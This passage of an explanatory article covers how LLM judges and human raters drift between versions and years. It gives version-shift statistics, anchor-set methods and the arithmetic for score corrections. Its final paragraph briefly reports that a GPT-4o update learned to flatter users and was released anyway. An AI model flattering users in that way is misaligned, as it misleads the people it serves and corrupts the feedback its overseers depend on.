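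Majority voting only slightly improved the accuracy of a weak judge, the smallest Qwen3 model, on LLMBar, from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared the scores that old and new versions of three judges gave the same proposals for machine-learning research. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores. A rank correlation of 1 means that both versions put the proposals in the same order.

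| Replacement | Average shift | Rank correlation | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Some reordering happens even when the same judge scores everything twice, but in all three cases the two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a different and relevant comment on each. A developer would have learned almost nothing from its average about what had gone wrong. After the same replacement, the judge could still tell good work from bad on a small set of code reviews.

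Gemma's scores shifted little on average, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Applying the same correction to every score can't fix this. Zhang and Yang also gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about the proposals. This hardly narrowed the gap between versions, so differences in background knowledge are probably not the main cause.

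They propose testing the judges with about 200 calls on a small set of proposals before any replacement. If more than half of the new scores fall on one value, or the new judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the developer should not use the new judge. If the ranking of the proposals changes more than it does between repeat runs, she should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, and more than 10% of pass/fail verdicts change as a result, she can adjust the scores.

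Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention after seeing much of their data. They then tried them on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and the test indicated that the scores needed adjusting. In the small set, scores shifted 0.45 standard deviations towards strictness and the verdict changed for 12.5% of the proposals. In the wider pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the verdict changed for 33%, which adjusting the scores reduced to 19%. The small set therefore showed correctly that there was a problem but underestimated its size.

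In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), upgrading the marking model within one family similarly shifted essay scores for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, by up to 13% of the scale.

### Records and anchor texts

The record of each label should include the rater's ID, the version of the instructions, the date, and the context the rater had. For a model judge, it should also include the program that turns the judge's output into a score. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, two judges debated each pair of answers, and the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. The researchers hadn't logged how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate.

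The developer also needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts that raters judge again at regular intervals. For the council summaries, she might keep 200, ranging in quality from poor to excellent, each with its report, its date and the shopkeeper it is for. She should keep them out of the training data.

Suppose the anchors averaged 3.8 last year and average 3.5 now, and the changes for individual texts have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the average change is

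1.0 / √200 ≈ 0.07

The fall of 0.3 is more than four times this, so the standard has moved. If the shift is the same for all kinds of text, the successor's 3.9 from the start of this section would correspond to about 4.2 on last year's scale. That is higher than the old model's 4.0, so the apparent small decline would be an improvement.

The improvement of 0.2 is less certain than the shift. If each model's average comes from 400 summaries with a standard deviation of 1.0, each average has a standard error of 0.05. The correction has a standard error of 0.07, so the standard error of the corrected difference is √(0.07² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.10. When the old model's summaries are still available, it is better to have today's raters judge both models together, because this needs no correction.

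The calculation also doesn't show whether readers in general have become stricter. Suppose ten people rated the anchors last year and ten others rated them this year, and people's leniency has a standard deviation of 0.4. The two groups' averages would typically differ by about 0.18 just because different people were chosen, so that could also explain a fall of 0.3. The correction remains valid if this year's ten also rated the successor. To learn whether individuals have changed, the developer would need some of last year's raters to judge the anchors again.

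### Checking that the shift is uniform

The developer can divide the anchors into weak, middling and strong texts and compare the changes. Both shifts in this table lower the overall average from 3.8 to 3.5.

| Anchor texts | Last year | This year, uniform shift | This year, uneven shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Middle third | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Strongest third | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

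If the shift is uneven and the successor's summaries resemble the middle third, the right correction is 0.1. This raises the successor's score from 3.9 to 4.0, the same as the old model's, so the improvement disappears.

She shouldn't sort the texts by last year's scores. Texts that scored too high by luck will tend to score lower the second time, and unlucky ones higher, which looks like an uneven shift even if no standard has changed. Zhang and Yang avoided this by sorting proposals by separate scores from human reviewers. Splitting 200 anchors into thirds puts about 67 texts in each group, and the difference between any two groups has a standard error of about 0.17, so she could detect a gap of 0.8 but not one of 0.2.

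The developer should compare anchors by length, format, subject and the system that wrote them, as well as by quality, and check whether the scores still put the texts in roughly the same order. If raters have come to dislike bullet points, for example, the anchors with bullet points will account for most of the fall in scores. A successor that writes plain paragraphs would then need little correction, and adding 0.3 to its score would overstate its quality.

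### When to relabel

It is best to choose the threshold before the new ratings arrive, based on the smallest shift that would change a decision. If that shift is 0.2 points, 200 anchors are enough, because they measure it to within about 0.14. Measuring it to within 0.10 would take 400.

If the shift is uniform and above the threshold, she has to correct for it when comparing averages from different years. The correction also matters for training, because a reward model trained on uncorrected scores from both years would overrate last year's texts by 0.3 points. Comparisons between two answers are less affected, but they go out of date if raters have changed what they value. If the shift is uneven or the order has changed, she has to relabel, starting with the kinds of text whose scores moved most.

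After the rules change, the developer can randomly split the anchors and have raters judge half under the old wording and half under the new wording in the same week. The difference between the halves estimates the effect of the wording, and any change from earlier ratings under the old wording comes from the raters.

Anchors also need replacing, because their subjects become dated and the best ones come to look ordinary. The developer can replace a quarter of them at a time and have the same people rate the old and new anchors together to keep the scales linked. Each link adds some error. Four links with a standard error of 0.07 each have a combined standard error of 0.14 if their errors are independent, and after enough links a comparison with the first year means little.

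An anchor set would probably have missed the problem with the GPT-4o update. The set's texts come from older models, so users could have scored them the same as before while the new model learned to flatter. Finding that kind of failure requires fresh answers from the newest model and people who judge more than whether those answers are pleasing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the update felt slightly off, but the company had no rule for weighing their reports against good test results, and it released the update.
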